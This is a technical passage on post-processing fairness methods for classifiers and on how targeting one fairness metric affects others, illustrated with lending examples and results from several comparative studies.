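*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested interventions at all three stages on synthetic data generated with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect individual records. The noise had made the models less fair. The interventions reversed this for metrics based on opportunity and parity, but a third metric did not follow the same pattern. In-processing gave weaker combinations of accuracy and fairness than post-processing, even after tuning.

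## Interventions on the model's outputs

Most post-processing methods directly set a different approval threshold for each group, which reweighing and exponentiated gradient often do indirectly. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged, so the developer can calculate its effect on every group metric before deployment, as long as the data used resemble the people the system will serve.

### Moving along the ROC curve

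Lowering a group's threshold moves the group along its ROC curve, so the lender approves more borrowers who would repay and more who would default. Equal opportunity requires thresholds that give the groups the same true positive rate. Demographic parity requires the same selection rate, which each group reaches where its ROC curve meets the line for that rate. If the scores are fine-grained, one fixed threshold per group is enough to meet either target.

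Equalized odds is harder because both groups need the same TPR and the same FPR, and their ROC curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender approves everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing between two thresholds. The lender approves everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability. This lets the lender reach points below each curve, and so choose any point that lies under both. The group whose scores are less informative at that point limits the rates the lender can achieve for both groups.

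The same idea works when the lender has only the model's yes-or-no decisions, not its scores. For each of the two groups, the lender chooses the probability of approving someone the model approved and the probability of approving someone it rejected. The equalized odds conditions and the expected loss are both linear in these four probabilities, so a linear program can find the values that satisfy equalized odds with the lowest expected loss.

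For the lender whose groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, the solution with the fewest errors is to reject 22% of group A's approved applicants at random and approve 6% of group B's rejected applicants at random. Both groups then have a TPR of 62.5% and an FPR of about 16%. The table compares this with the earlier example, in which the lender reached equalized odds by lowering group B's threshold.

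| Gap (A minus B, in points) | Start | Lower threshold for B | Randomized decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Selection rate | 30 | 18 | 14 |
| Precision | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| False omission rate | 10 | 14 | 21 |
| Error rate | 4 | 0 | 7 |

Both solutions satisfy equalized odds exactly, but their spillover differs. Randomizing narrows the selection gap more, but it also widens the false omission gap more, because many of the people it rejects in group A would have repaid. It also raises the overall error rate from 18% to 23%. To predict the spillover, the developer therefore has to know both the target and where on the graph each group ends up.

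Hardt and colleagues applied several rules to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and compared the results for four racial groups. They assumed a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 18% chance of defaulting.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single threshold for all groups, Black applicants who would repay had a much harder time getting a loan than comparable white or Asian applicants. Demographic parity reversed this gap, making loans easier to get for Black applicants who would repay. Equal opportunity closed the gap in true positive rate (the share of applicants who would repay that get loans), but it made loans easier to get for minority applicants who would default than for white applicants who would default. Equalized odds removed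 that difference too, but slightly fewer of the applicants who would have repaid got loans in every group.

### Calculating spillover before deployment

TPR, FPR and the base rate determine every other rate, so a developer who has each group's ROC curve and base rate can calculate all the gaps between the groups for any pair of thresholds.

No such calculation is possible for interventions on the data or the training, because they produce a new model with new ROC curves. This is the main reason to think spillover is most predictable in post-processing.

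Jiang and Dobriban measured how a post-processing method by Xian and Zhao affects fairness metrics it does not target. They applied the method to a neural network's outputs on COMPAS and on ACSIncome, a newer US census dataset, targeting either demographic parity or equalized odds. They used two groups for COMPAS and five for ACSIncome. The gaps below are averages over 50 runs, in percentage points.

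| Gap | COMPAS: before | Parity target | Odds target | ACSIncome: before | Parity target | Odds target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 28 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 6 | 12 |
| True positive rate | 27 | 4 | 9 | 24 | 7 | 6 |
| False positive rate | 19 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Precision | 7 | 15 | 14 | 23 | 35 | 33 |
| False omission rate | 3 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 14 |

Targeting either demographic parity or equalized odds greatly narrowed the selection and TPR gaps but widened the gaps in precision and false omission rates. Both targets therefore worsened sufficiency, which mattered more here than the choice between them. Accuracy fell by only one point in each case.

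Targeting sufficiency usually means lowering the threshold for the group with the higher base rate, whereas demographic parity normally requires raising it. With calibrated scores and a common threshold, that group usually has both higher precision and a higher false omission rate, and lowering its threshold reduces both. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, worked out the most accurate decisions that satisfy sufficiency when scores take a limited number of values. These decisions usually require some randomization in at least one group.

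On COMPAS, however, a rule with two fixed cutoffs came very close to the optimum. It labels white defendants high risk from a score of 7 and all others from a score of 6. Its accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 68.1% without any fairness constraint. ProPublica had already found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants with the same cutoff for everyone, and the lower cutoff for non-white defendants probably widens that gap. Even so, no other rule satisfying sufficiency came closer to equalized odds by Benger and Ligett's measure.

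### Reject-option classification

Reject-option classification changes only the decisions the model is least sure about. In *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018) assume that past decision-makers scored each person on merit, then added a fixed amount for the favored group and subtracted it for the deprived group. The adjustment cannot change the outcome for someone with a very high or very low score, so biased decisions should be concentrated near the cutoff.

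The method defines a band of scores around 50%. Inside the band, everyone from the deprived group gets the favorable decision and everyone from the favored group gets the unfavorable one. Outside it, the model's decisions are unchanged. A variant by Kamiran and colleagues instead reassigns decisions for people on whom several classifiers disagree.

With a band of 15 points on each side, the lender would approve people in group A who score at least 65% and people in group B who score at least 35%. Exponentiated gradient produced the same thresholds in the earlier example, and reweighing produced 65% and 32%. If the underlying scores are the same, the three methods make nearly the same decisions and have nearly the same spillover, even though they act at different stages.

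The band also raises group A's threshold as it lowers group B's. Lowering group B's threshold already widened the lender's gaps in precision and false omission rate, and raising group A's widens them further.

If the scores are calibrated, the band limits the harm to accuracy. Rejecting someone with a 65% chance of repaying is wrong 65% of the time, while approving them is wrong 35% of the time, so each changed decision adds at most 0.3 expected errors. The argument about bias is weaker, because a model can be unsure about someone when the features carry little information about them, and past discrimination may not have affected everyone equally.

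The implementation in AIF360 also searches for the cutoff at the center of the band. By default, it tries 100 cutoffs and 50 band widths and aims to keep the selection gap within 5 percentage points. Whichever target the developer chooses, the search produces one threshold for each group, so the same calculation gives the remaining gaps.

### Calibrated equalized odds

Some users need the scores themselves to stay calibrated. If a score of 30% meant different risks for different racial groups, a judge would have a reason to consider race when reading it. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that calibration is compatible with only one error constraint. The paper's method therefore does not achieve full equalized odds, although it has become known as "calibrated equalized odds".

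They measure errors by average scores. The generalized false positive rate is the average score of people with negative outcomes, and the generalized false negative rate is the average shortfall from 100% among people with positive outcomes. In a group with base rate p and calibrated scores:

generalized false negative rate = (1 − p)/p × generalized false positive rate

On a graph of the two error rates, each group's calibrated scores must lie on a straight line through the origin, with a slope set by the group's base rate. Lines with different slopes meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. Calibrated scores therefore cannot equalize both error rates across groups with different base rates unless prediction is perfect, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved. It may still be possible to equalize one of the error rates, or one weighted sum of the two. Pleiss and colleagues prove that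 adding a second, different equality constraint of this kind again requires perfect prediction.

Their method cannot improve the scores of the group with the higher error rate, because it assumes that the developer has already done as well as possible. Instead it worsens the other group's scores. It replaces a randomly chosen share of them with that group's base rate, which keeps the scores calibrated because a random sample of the group has the group's base rate. The share is:

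share replaced = (error rate to match − current error rate) / (error rate if everyone received the base rate − current error rate)

Suppose the lender has calibrated scores with the averages below and wants equal generalized false negative rates.

| Average score | Group A | Group B | Group A after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Would default | 30% | 10% | 40% |

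Group A's false negative rate is 30% and group B's is 40%. If everyone in group A received a score of 50%, group A's rate would be 50%. To match group B's rate, the lender must therefore replace (40 − 30)/(50 − 30), or half, of group A's scores with 50%. This closes the gap among good borrowers but widens the gap among bad borrowers from 20 points to 30.

The lender could not equalize the false positive rates instead. Group B's rate would have to rise from 10% to 30%, but giving everyone in group B the base rate as their score raises it only to 20%, the highest rate a calibrated score can produce.

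On the Adult dataset, Pleiss and colleagues equalized the false negative rates of men and women while keeping the scores roughly calibrated, but the false positive gap widened and overall errors increased. On COMPAS, they could not equalize false positive rates between Black and white defendants because the original scores were too close to uninformative. In a heart-disease dataset of 906 adults, they weighted missed cases three times as heavily as false alarms. The two age groups already had nearly equal weighted errors, so the method changed little.

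They conclude that equalizing one error rate necessarily widens the gap in the other, but their own equation allows exceptions. If group A's averages were 60% and 40% and group B's were 68% and 8%, group B would have lower rates of both errors. Worsening group B's scores until the false negative rates matched would narrow the false positive gap from 32 points to 30. Equalizing one error rate widens the gap in the other when the group whose scores get worse already has the higher rate of the other error, as group A did in the first example.

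These guarantees apply to scores and can fail when someone turns them into decisions. About 31% of men in the Adult data have a high income, so every man whose score the method replaces receives a score of about 31%. A 50% cutoff then classifies all of these men as low earners, whatever their education or occupation. Pleiss and colleagues say that withholding information at random is hard to accept in settings such as health care and criminal justice, and suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

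### How reliably thresholds reach their target

All these calculations use rates estimated from a sample, and the estimates can be wrong. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested how well ThresholdOptimizer works on new records. This method, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, sets group-specific thresholds and randomizes between them where necessary. Narla ran eight evaluations on seven data sources, using the same law school data twice. All eight evaluations used logistic regression and gradient boosting, and five also used random forests.

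This produced 21 combinations of model and evaluation. With demographic parity as the constraint, the selection gap changed as follows.

| Starting gap | Combinations | Gap shrank | Gap grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Narla scored the demographic parity constraint on the selection gap and the equalized odds constraint on the equalized odds gap. Under the equalized odds constraint, the targeted gap shrank in 15 of the 21 combinations. Because each constraint was scored only on its own target, Narla's counts measure whether the method reliably improves that target and are not evidence about spillover to other metrics.

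The five failures among the large starting gaps depended on how Narla measured the gap and fitted the thresholds. The selection gap was the difference between the highest and lowest group selection rates, however small the groups. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so one changed prediction could move the first group's rate by 14 percentage points and the second's by 100. A second check concerned the thresholds, which the method had chosen using the same records that trained the model. A random forest fits those records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores for new people.

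Narla repeated the analysis excluding groups with fewer than 30 test records, and separately with thresholds fitted on held-out data. The table shows the five failures, plus one from the middle range.

| Model and data | Selection gap as first measured | Check | Selection gap under the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | 54.5 → 71.4 | Small groups dropped | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| Random forest, COMPAS | 56.8 → 71.4 | Small groups dropped | 20.2 → 16.3 |
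| Logistic regression, census income | 30.1 → 34.8 | Small groups dropped | 30.1 → 11.4 |
| Gradient boosting, census income | 30.2 → 37.3 | Small groups dropped | 30.2 → 7.8 |
| Random forest, student grades | 23.5 → 36.3 | Held-out thresholds | 23.5 → 0.7 |
| Random forest, MEPS | 8.9 → 25.3 | Held-out thresholds | 8.6 → 3.7 |

All six reversed. Dropping small groups removed only 8 of 1,235 test records in COMPAS and 30 of 20,000 in the census data, but it left the treatment of those groups unmeasured. Held-out thresholds were not better for every model. On the student and MEPS data, logistic regression and gradient boosting improved less with them than with the original thresholds.

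The evidence that the method harms models with small gaps is weak. It comes from four combinations on two lending datasets, and a gap that starts near zero has little room to shrink. The largest of the three increases was from 0.9 to 3.1 points, in farm loans grouped by type of business, and another was only 0.1 points. All the gaps stayed well within AIF360's conventional limit of 10 points.

Every before-and-after comparison in the study also mixes the effect of the fairness constraint with the effect of a change in the decision objective. The original models used the standard decision threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal weight however common they are. To separate the two effects, Narla would have needed a model that maximized balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint, and the study did not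 include one.

The same problem makes the study's one direct test of spillover harder to interpret. Narla applied the equalized odds constraint to a gradient boosting model and measured the ratio of each racial group's rate of high-income predictions to the rate for white respondents. Five groups started with ratios below 0.8. Four of these ratios rose above 0.8, including the one for Black respondents, which went from 0.72 to 0.83, and the fifth ended just below. Equalized odds often improves selection rates when the starting gap is large, but the new objective may have produced part of the improvement.

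Its effect is clearest in loans from Lending Club, an online lender, where Narla compared four income bands. Before the intervention, gradient boosting predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers, and it did so 2.8 times as often in the lowest band as in the highest. Afterward the ratio was 0.97, near parity, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every band. Since 20% of all borrowers defaulted, at least half of those it flagged did not.

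Flagging the bands at equal rates also made equal precision unlikely. Actual defaults were 1.44 times as common in the lowest band as in the highest, so equal precision required the model to catch a share of defaulters in the highest band 1.44 times as high as in the lowest.

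## What large comparisons found, and which metrics move together

Experiments on one or two methods show that spillover can help or harm, but not how often it does either. Larger comparisons apply many methods to the same tasks and measure the same metrics each time. Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods. Fifteen were versions of the ten methods in AIF360, three of which let the user choose a target. The other two were Fair-SMOTE and Fairway. Fairway removes ambiguous training records, then tunes a model for accuracy and fairness together.

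The study used eight tasks, each pairing one of five datasets with one protected attribute, and seven models: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks. One method does not support two of the tasks, which left 938 combinations of method, task and model. Each combination was run 50 times, training on a random 70% of the records and testing on the rest. An improvement counted only if the absolute gap was significantly smaller, at the 5% level, than in ordinary models.

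| Gap | Combinations in which it shrank significantly |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | 59% |
| True positive rate | 52% |
| Average odds | 50% |
| Error rate | 24% |

The average odds gap here is the mean of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps. In the last row, the remaining 76% of combinations include both wider gaps and changes too small to be significant.

These percentages mix targeted and untargeted effects. Most of the methods target the selection gap or the gaps in error rates given the outcome. Almost none targets the overall error rate, so the 24% is the closest of the four figures to a pure measure of spillover. The study included no sufficiency metrics, so it provides no evidence about the gaps in precision and false omission rates, which widened in many of the smaller experiments.

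### Whether the choice of target matters

Three of the 17 methods are versions of reject-option classification that differ only in which fairness metric they target. Chen and colleagues ranked all the methods on each metric for each of the 56 task-model pairs, then averaged the ranks. A lower average rank is better.

| Method (target) | Selection gap | Average odds gap | TPR gap | Error-rate gap |
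|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option (selection gap) | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Reject option (average odds) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Reject option (TPR gap) | 11 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Randomized decisions (equalized odds) | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Calibrated equalized odds (weighted errors) | 14 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Learned fair representations | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |

Targeting the selection gap made a large difference to that gap. The version targeting it had an average rank of 4 on the gap, compared with 10 and 11 for the other two versions. Targeting either of the other two metrics made little difference to that metric. The version targeting average odds did slightly worse on average odds than the version targeting the selection gap, and the version targeting the TPR gap did slightly worse on the TPR gap than the version targeting average odds.

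The table shows the same pattern in the share of individual runs that failed, meaning that accuracy fell and the gap grew.

| Reject-option target | Selection gap grew | Average odds gap grew |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gap | 1.3% | 22.6% |
| Average odds | 32.0% | 17.3% |

Targeting the selection gap almost eliminated this kind of failure on that metric, but targeting average odds reduced failures on average odds only from 22.6% to 17.3%. A difference in definitions may partly explain the smaller reduction. AIF360 has both a signed and an absolute version of average odds, and Chen and colleagues measured the absolute one. If the method's search used the signed version, gaps with opposite signs could have canceled.

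The version of calibrated equalized odds that weights false positives and false negatives together had the worst average rank on three metrics but tied for the best on the gap in overall error rate. This fits its target, since the overall error rate also combines the two kinds of error.

Chen and colleagues conclude that methods designed for one metric tend to have poor fairness overall. One of their examples is a version of the meta-classifier that targets the false discovery rate, but the study measured this method's effects only on other metrics. The conclusion is better supported for the version of calibrated equalized odds that targets false negative rates. It had an average rank of 11 on the TPR gap, even though that gap is the same size as the gap in false negative rates. One likely reason is that the method equalizes average scores, whereas the study measured decisions.

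### Why the error-rate gap behaves differently

Learned fair representations had the best average rank on three metrics and the worst on the error-rate gap. The method also caused large, significant losses in predictive performance in 89% of cases. Both results probably occur because the method pushes models toward making the same decision about everyone. A model that does this has the same selection, true positive and false positive rates in every group, but its error rate in each group is the share of people for whom that decision is wrong. On the Adult dataset, predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong for 31% of men and 11% of women.

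Chen and colleagues created a baseline by deliberately degrading models, replacing a random share of each model's decisions, from 10% to 100%, with the more common outcome. The table shows the results of this procedure for the lender whose groups have base rates of 50% and 20%. Most of its applicants would default, so the replacement decision is always a rejection.

| Gap (A minus B, in points) | Start | Half replaced | All replaced |
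|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Error rate | 4 | 17 | 30 |
| Precision | 20 | 20 | undefined |
| False omission rate | 10 | 24 | 30 |

Randomly rejecting half of the applicants the lender would have approved halves the first three gaps and more than quadruples the error-rate gap. Precision does not change, because the random rejections remove the same share of good and bad borrowers. The false omission gap more than doubles, because group A has more good borrowers among the newly rejected.

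A fairness method can therefore improve the selection, TPR and average odds gaps together just by making a model less informative. To check for this, Chen and colleagues tested whether each method achieved a better trade-off between fairness and performance than random replacement. They left out the error-rate gap because this comparison does not work for it. Reweighing did best, either beating random replacement or improving both fairness and performance in 77% of cases. Across all methods, 25% of cases ended with a wider gap and worse performance.

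### Correlations between changes

Chen and colleagues also calculated how closely the changes in each pair of metrics followed each other, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two sets of changes have the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The last column shows how many of the 56 pairs of task and model had the same significant pattern.

| Gaps compared | Correlation, all combinations | Same pattern within task and model |
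|---|---|---|
| Average odds and TPR | 0.906 | 56 of 56 |
| Selection rate and average odds | 0.865 | 55 of 56 |
| Selection rate and TPR | 0.688 | 34 of 56 |
| Error rate and selection rate | −0.154 | 10 of 56 |
| Error rate and average odds | −0.218 | 8 of 56 |
| Error rate and TPR | −0.263 | 16 of 56 |

The highest correlation, 0.906 between the TPR gap and average odds, is partly built into the definitions, because average odds is the average of the TPR and FPR gaps. If changes in the two gaps were unrelated but varied equally, each would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with their average. The observed correlation is higher, so the two gaps did tend to move together, but less closely than 0.906 suggests.

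The selection gap is also related arithmetically to the TPR and FPR gaps. Rivas and Frank's formula weights the TPR gap by the base rate and the FPR gap by one minus the base rate. In the Bank Marketing data, only 12.7% of people have the positive outcome, so a 10-point change in the TPR gap moves the selection gap by about 1.3 points, while the same change in the FPR gap moves it by about 8.7 points. This helps explain why the selection gap followed average odds, which includes the FPR gap, more closely than the TPR gap alone.

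The 34 of 56 in the third row is hard to interpret because each pair of task and model has only 16 or 17 changes, one per method. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the test may have missed a moderate positive correlation in some of the other 22 pairs.

Chen and colleagues say that methods that reduce the error-rate gap often increase the other gaps. But the correlations are weak (−0.15 to −0.26), so a developer who knows how the selection or TPR gap changed can infer almost nothing about the error-rate gap.

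Changes in two gaps can be highly correlated even when the gaps don't shrink together. Suppose three methods change the selection gap by −10, −5 and −1 points, and the TPR gap by −2, +3 and +8 points. Both sets of changes rank the methods in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But all three methods narrow the selection gap, while two of them widen the TPR gap. Assessing spillover therefore also requires counting how often both gaps shrink.

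### Causal and sufficiency metrics

*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 versions of 13 methods on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. It measured the ratio of selection rates, the gaps in true positive and true negative rates, a measure of individual discrimination, and the total effect. The total effect is a causal metric that estimates how much the chance of a positive prediction would change after directly changing only the protected attribute and letting the consequences follow.

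One comparison found that every method improved the metric it targeted. Untargeted metrics often improved too, but the results varied by dataset and were generally unpredictable. No method achieved perfect fairness on all five metrics. One came close on German Credit, where the gaps between groups were already fairly small without any intervention. Many methods reversed a gap, though usually only slightly.

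The claim about targets is stronger than Chen and colleagues' results support, perhaps because Islam and colleagues used only three datasets in their main comparison, and only logistic regression for the methods that need a separate model. The claim also cannot cover every method they tested, because one version targets predictive parity and none of the five metrics measures precision. When they added errors to the training data, methods that act on the data or the training often missed their targets, while post-processing was more reliable.

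Methods based on causal metrics consistently improved the total effect, but other methods changed it unpredictably and often made it worse, especially the part that runs directly from the protected attribute to the prediction. In the Adult dataset, most of the effect of sex on income runs indirectly, through features such as occupation, education and working hours. A model can equalize selection rates by counting sex itself in women's favor, which offsets these indirect effects but creates a direct one. The negative weight on the protected attribute in the adversarial training simulation worked in much the same way.

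*FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) tested 12 methods and six models on seven health datasets. Some datasets have several protected attributes, so there were 792 combinations in total. The 11 fairness metrics include sufficiency metrics: equal precision across groups, equal false omission rates, and a criterion that requires both. A metric passes if the difference between groups is below 15 points or, in a second version, if the ratio is between about 0.74 and 1.35.

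On records of US diabetes patients, ordinary models passed 9 to 11 of the 11 ratio tests before any intervention. Criscuolo and colleagues attribute this to a balanced dataset and argue that a model can perform well without being less fair. A more specific explanation may be that the groups' base rates were only about two points apart, if the paper's figures are read as rates within each group, so the conflicts between families of metrics almost disappear. The models were also weak. The most accurate was right 61.6% of the time, and the decision tree, which passed all 11 tests, was right 54.0% of the time. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right about 57% of the time.

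Base rates were nearly equal in a dataset of 878 sepsis patients, where about 4% of men and 4% of women died, but the models passed fewer tests there than on any other dataset in the same category. There were only about 35 deaths, split over five rounds of testing, so a single prediction can change a group's rates substantially. The count of passed tests also took variation between rounds into account, so noisy estimates made a pass less likely.

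One example is sex differences in predicting Alzheimer's disease, where the base rates for the two sexes were about 36% and 34%. The prejudice remover, which targets demographic parity, improved the metrics for equal opportunity and false omission rates, with an accuracy of 82.8%. Optimized pre-processing improved most of the metrics but reduced accuracy from 83.7% to 71.4%. The model used for that comparison had already passed all 11 tests on average, so these improvements are little evidence of how the methods would perform on a dataset with large gaps and unequal base rates.

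### Sorting metrics into clusters

If several metrics always change together, a developer could measure one and ignore the others. Majumder and colleagues looked for such groups among the 26 metrics they had calculated for ordinary models, reweighing and the meta-classifier. They correlated the metrics' values over repeated splits of seven datasets and merged the most similar metrics step by step into seven clusters.

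| Cluster | Metrics |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gaps and ratios in selection, true positive, false positive and false negative rates; signed average odds |
| 2 | Gaps and ratios in false omission and error rates |
| 3 | Gap and ratio in false discovery rates |
| 4 | Absolute average odds; a measure of how much the model amplifies bias in the data |
| 5 | Three measures of inequality between individuals |
| 6 | Six measures of inequality between groups |
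| 7 | Overall selection rate |

Selection rates cluster with error rates given the outcome, which agrees with the correlations that Chen and colleagues found. Of the two sufficiency metrics, false discovery rates form their own cluster, while false omission rates share one with error rates.

Majumder and colleagues recommend choosing the type of fairness that matters and then testing one metric from each cluster. But in their own reweighing results on COMPAS, the error-rate gap shrank while the false omission gap, which is in the same cluster, grew. A developer who tested only the error-rate gap from that cluster would have missed the harm.

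Their clustering method makes such cases possible. They defined the distance between two metrics as one minus the absolute correlation, so metrics that move in opposite directions count as similar. They stopped merging at a distance of 0.57, which allows clusters to join when the average absolute correlation between their members is as low as 0.43. The values also vary between random splits of the data, so the correlations partly reflect sampling rather than the effects of interventions.

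Metrics in the same cluster can also give different verdicts. On Adult, the ordinary model counted as unfair on six of the eight metrics in the first cluster but fair on the other two, the gap and the ratio in false positive rates. The signed and absolute versions of average odds fell into different clusters, although they differ only in how they treat gaps with opposite signs.

Majumder and colleagues suggest ignoring the clusters that measure inequality between individuals and between groups, because their values barely changed. The changes were small partly because of the metrics' scale. Several of the between-group measures had medians of around 0.002 on COMPAS, heart disease and German Credit, far below the 0.1 limit above which a result counts as unfair. A metric that never comes near its limit can't be used to flag unfairness, but a small change in it could still be large relative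 to its usual size.

### Choosing representative metrics

Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) argue that the correlations have to be estimated separately for each dataset and type of model. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Divide the training records into four sets by group and outcome.
2. Draw a new training set with random proportions of the four, and train a model on it.
3. Discard the model if its accuracy is too low. Otherwise, calculate 16 fairness metrics.
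4. Sample 1,000 models in this way and calculate the correlation between each pair of metrics.
5. Repeat the whole process 30 times and average the correlations.
6. Pick a metric at random as a representative and assign to it every metric whose correlation with it is above a threshold, such as 0.5. Continue with the metrics that remain.

They repeat the last step several times and keep the smallest set of representatives. The estimates were stable over the 30 rounds, but the number of representatives varied with the dataset and the model. Neural networks generally needed more representatives than logistic regression because their metrics were less closely correlated. A set from one study may therefore not suit another model, even one trained on the same data.

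To test the idea, Anahideh and colleagues used exponentiated gradient to reduce the gap in one representative metric and measured the others. On German Credit, targeting equal opportunity also reduced the gap in selection rates, which belonged to the same cluster. Targeting equalized odds made predictive parity worse. The estimated correlation between those two metrics was only 0.02, so an untargeted metric can get worse even when its correlation with the targeted one is near zero.

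They also report a strong negative correlation between the equal opportunity gap and the gap in false negative rates, and say that reducing the first will worsen the second. This conflict is only a matter of sign. The equal opportunity gap compares true positive rates, which are the complements of false negative rates, so the two gaps always have the same absolute size. The published formulas seem to take the absolute value of the false negative gap but not of the equal opportunity gap. If the disadvantaged group's true positive rate is 20 points lower, the false negative gap is +20 and the equal opportunity gap is −20. As the groups' rates converge, the positive number falls toward zero and the negative one rises toward it, which produces a negative correlation even though both gaps have narrowed.

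The paper proves that reducing a representative metric's gap also reduces the gaps it represents, but the proof assumes that if one gap shrinks by some amount, the other shrinks by that amount multiplied by their correlation. This is true only on average, and only if the two gaps have equal variance and a linear relationship. The intervention must also change the model in the same way that resampling the training data does. The result is a reasonable guess, but not a guarantee for any single model.

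### Measures of compatibility and disagreement

Two newer papers try to summarize the relationship between metrics in a single number. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Measuring and Explaining Metric Compatibility* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) splits each metric into contributions from individual features and combinations of features. Two metrics are compatible if the same features push them in the same direction, and conflict if the features push them in opposite directions. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions, which ranges from −1 to 1.

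In tests with six datasets, seven models and six fairness methods, the median compatibility between fairness and predictive performance was about zero, so the two were more often unrelated than opposed. A few features and simple combinations caused most of the conflicts. Fairness methods weakened both the conflicts and the synergies between metrics, moving compatibility scores toward zero. A metric chosen to represent others before an intervention may therefore represent them less well afterward.

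In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) proposes an index of how differently several metrics rate the same groups. The index averages the disagreement in the metrics' rescaled values and in how they rank the groups, so zero means complete agreement. In tests on face recognition, Alsayed reported values between 1.10 and 1.14 for one model and between 0.99 and 1.05 for another, and interpreted these as substantial disagreement.

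The evidence is weak because Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, as the dataset has no demographic labels. The metrics also agree almost completely in a table of example results. From the first group to the fourth, accuracy falls from 90% to 83%, while the false positive rate rises from 5% to 10% and the false negative rate from 3% to 6%. The groups rank in the same order on all three metrics.

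The index may be high because higher values are better for accuracy but worse for error rates. The formula gives 0.91 for the example figures as they stand. Replacing accuracy with the error rate, which contains the same information, reduces the result to 0.02.

### When one metric can stand in for another

The safest substitutions follow from definitions, because no dataset or intervention can break them.

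| Measured | What it reveals about other metrics |
|---|---|
| TPR gap | The false negative gap has the same absolute size |
| Precision gap | The false discovery gap has the same absolute size |
| Absolute average odds gap | Neither the TPR gap nor the FPR gap can be more than twice as large |
| Base rate, TPR and FPR in each group | The size and direction of every gap discussed here |

The guarantee in the third row holds in only one direction. An average odds gap of 5 points means the TPR gap is at most 10, but a small TPR gap places no useful limit on the average odds gap, because the FPR gap may be large. The signed version of average odds gives no such guarantee.

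The selection gap is a less reliable substitute for the TPR and average odds gaps. Given the evidence from Chen and colleagues, it is a reasonable first guess that a method that greatly reduces one of these gaps will also reduce the others. But the guess can fail once a gap overshoots zero, and a classifier can select two groups at equal rates yet have very different true positive rates for them. Before using one gap in place of another, a developer should test the same intervention on similar data and count how often both gaps shrink.

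The selection gap and the TPR gap cannot replace measurements of the gaps in error rate, precision or false omission rate. Both correlate too weakly with the error-rate gap, and precision and false omission rates often become less equal when selection and true positive rates become more equal. The two sufficiency gaps, in precision and false omission rate, cannot replace each other either, because groups can have equal precision but very unequal false omission rates.

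Measuring one metric in place of others also saves little work. All of these gaps come from the same four confusion-matrix cells for each group, so a developer who can calculate one already has the data for the rest. A shorter list of metrics is more useful in training, where each additional constraint makes the problem harder to solve.

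## What decides whether spillover helps or harms

The same fairness method can narrow an untargeted gap on one dataset and widen it on another. Islam and colleagues called such effects generally unpredictable, and the relationships that Chen and colleagues measured varied across 56 pairs of task and model. A developer can identify the causes of much of this variation, starting with the base rates.

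### Real and recorded differences in base rates

Recorded base rates can differ between groups for two reasons. Under historical bias, past or present unfairness has changed the outcomes themselves, as when lower pay causes more people in one group to default. Under measurement bias, the records misstate the outcomes, as when bank clerks give men more time to repay before recording a default.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and 500 in each would repay. Past loan officers wrongly recorded 200 of group B's good borrowers as defaulters, effectively at random. Group B's recorded base rate is then 30% instead of 50%. A model trained on these records with group membership as a feature will estimate group B's repayment chances at 0.6 times their true values. At a 50% cutoff, it approves people in group B only if their true chance of repaying is at least 83%.

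Suppose the model approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in group A, but 60% and 8% in group B. The bank then lowers group B's threshold until it approves half of each group. The table shows the resulting gaps, measured first by the true outcomes and then by the recorded ones. All the figures are invented.

| Gap (A minus B, in points) | True outcomes: before | True outcomes: after | Records: before | Records: after |
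|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 12 | 0 | −3 | −17 |
| Precision | −8 | 0 | 27 | 32 |
| False omission rate | −10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Error rate | −4 | 0 | −8 | −12 |

Demographic parity closes every gap when measured against the true outcomes. Multiplying every group B applicant's chance by 0.6 does not change their order, so the model still ranks them correctly. If the features are equally informative in both groups, approving the top half of group B selects the same mix of good and bad borrowers as in group A.

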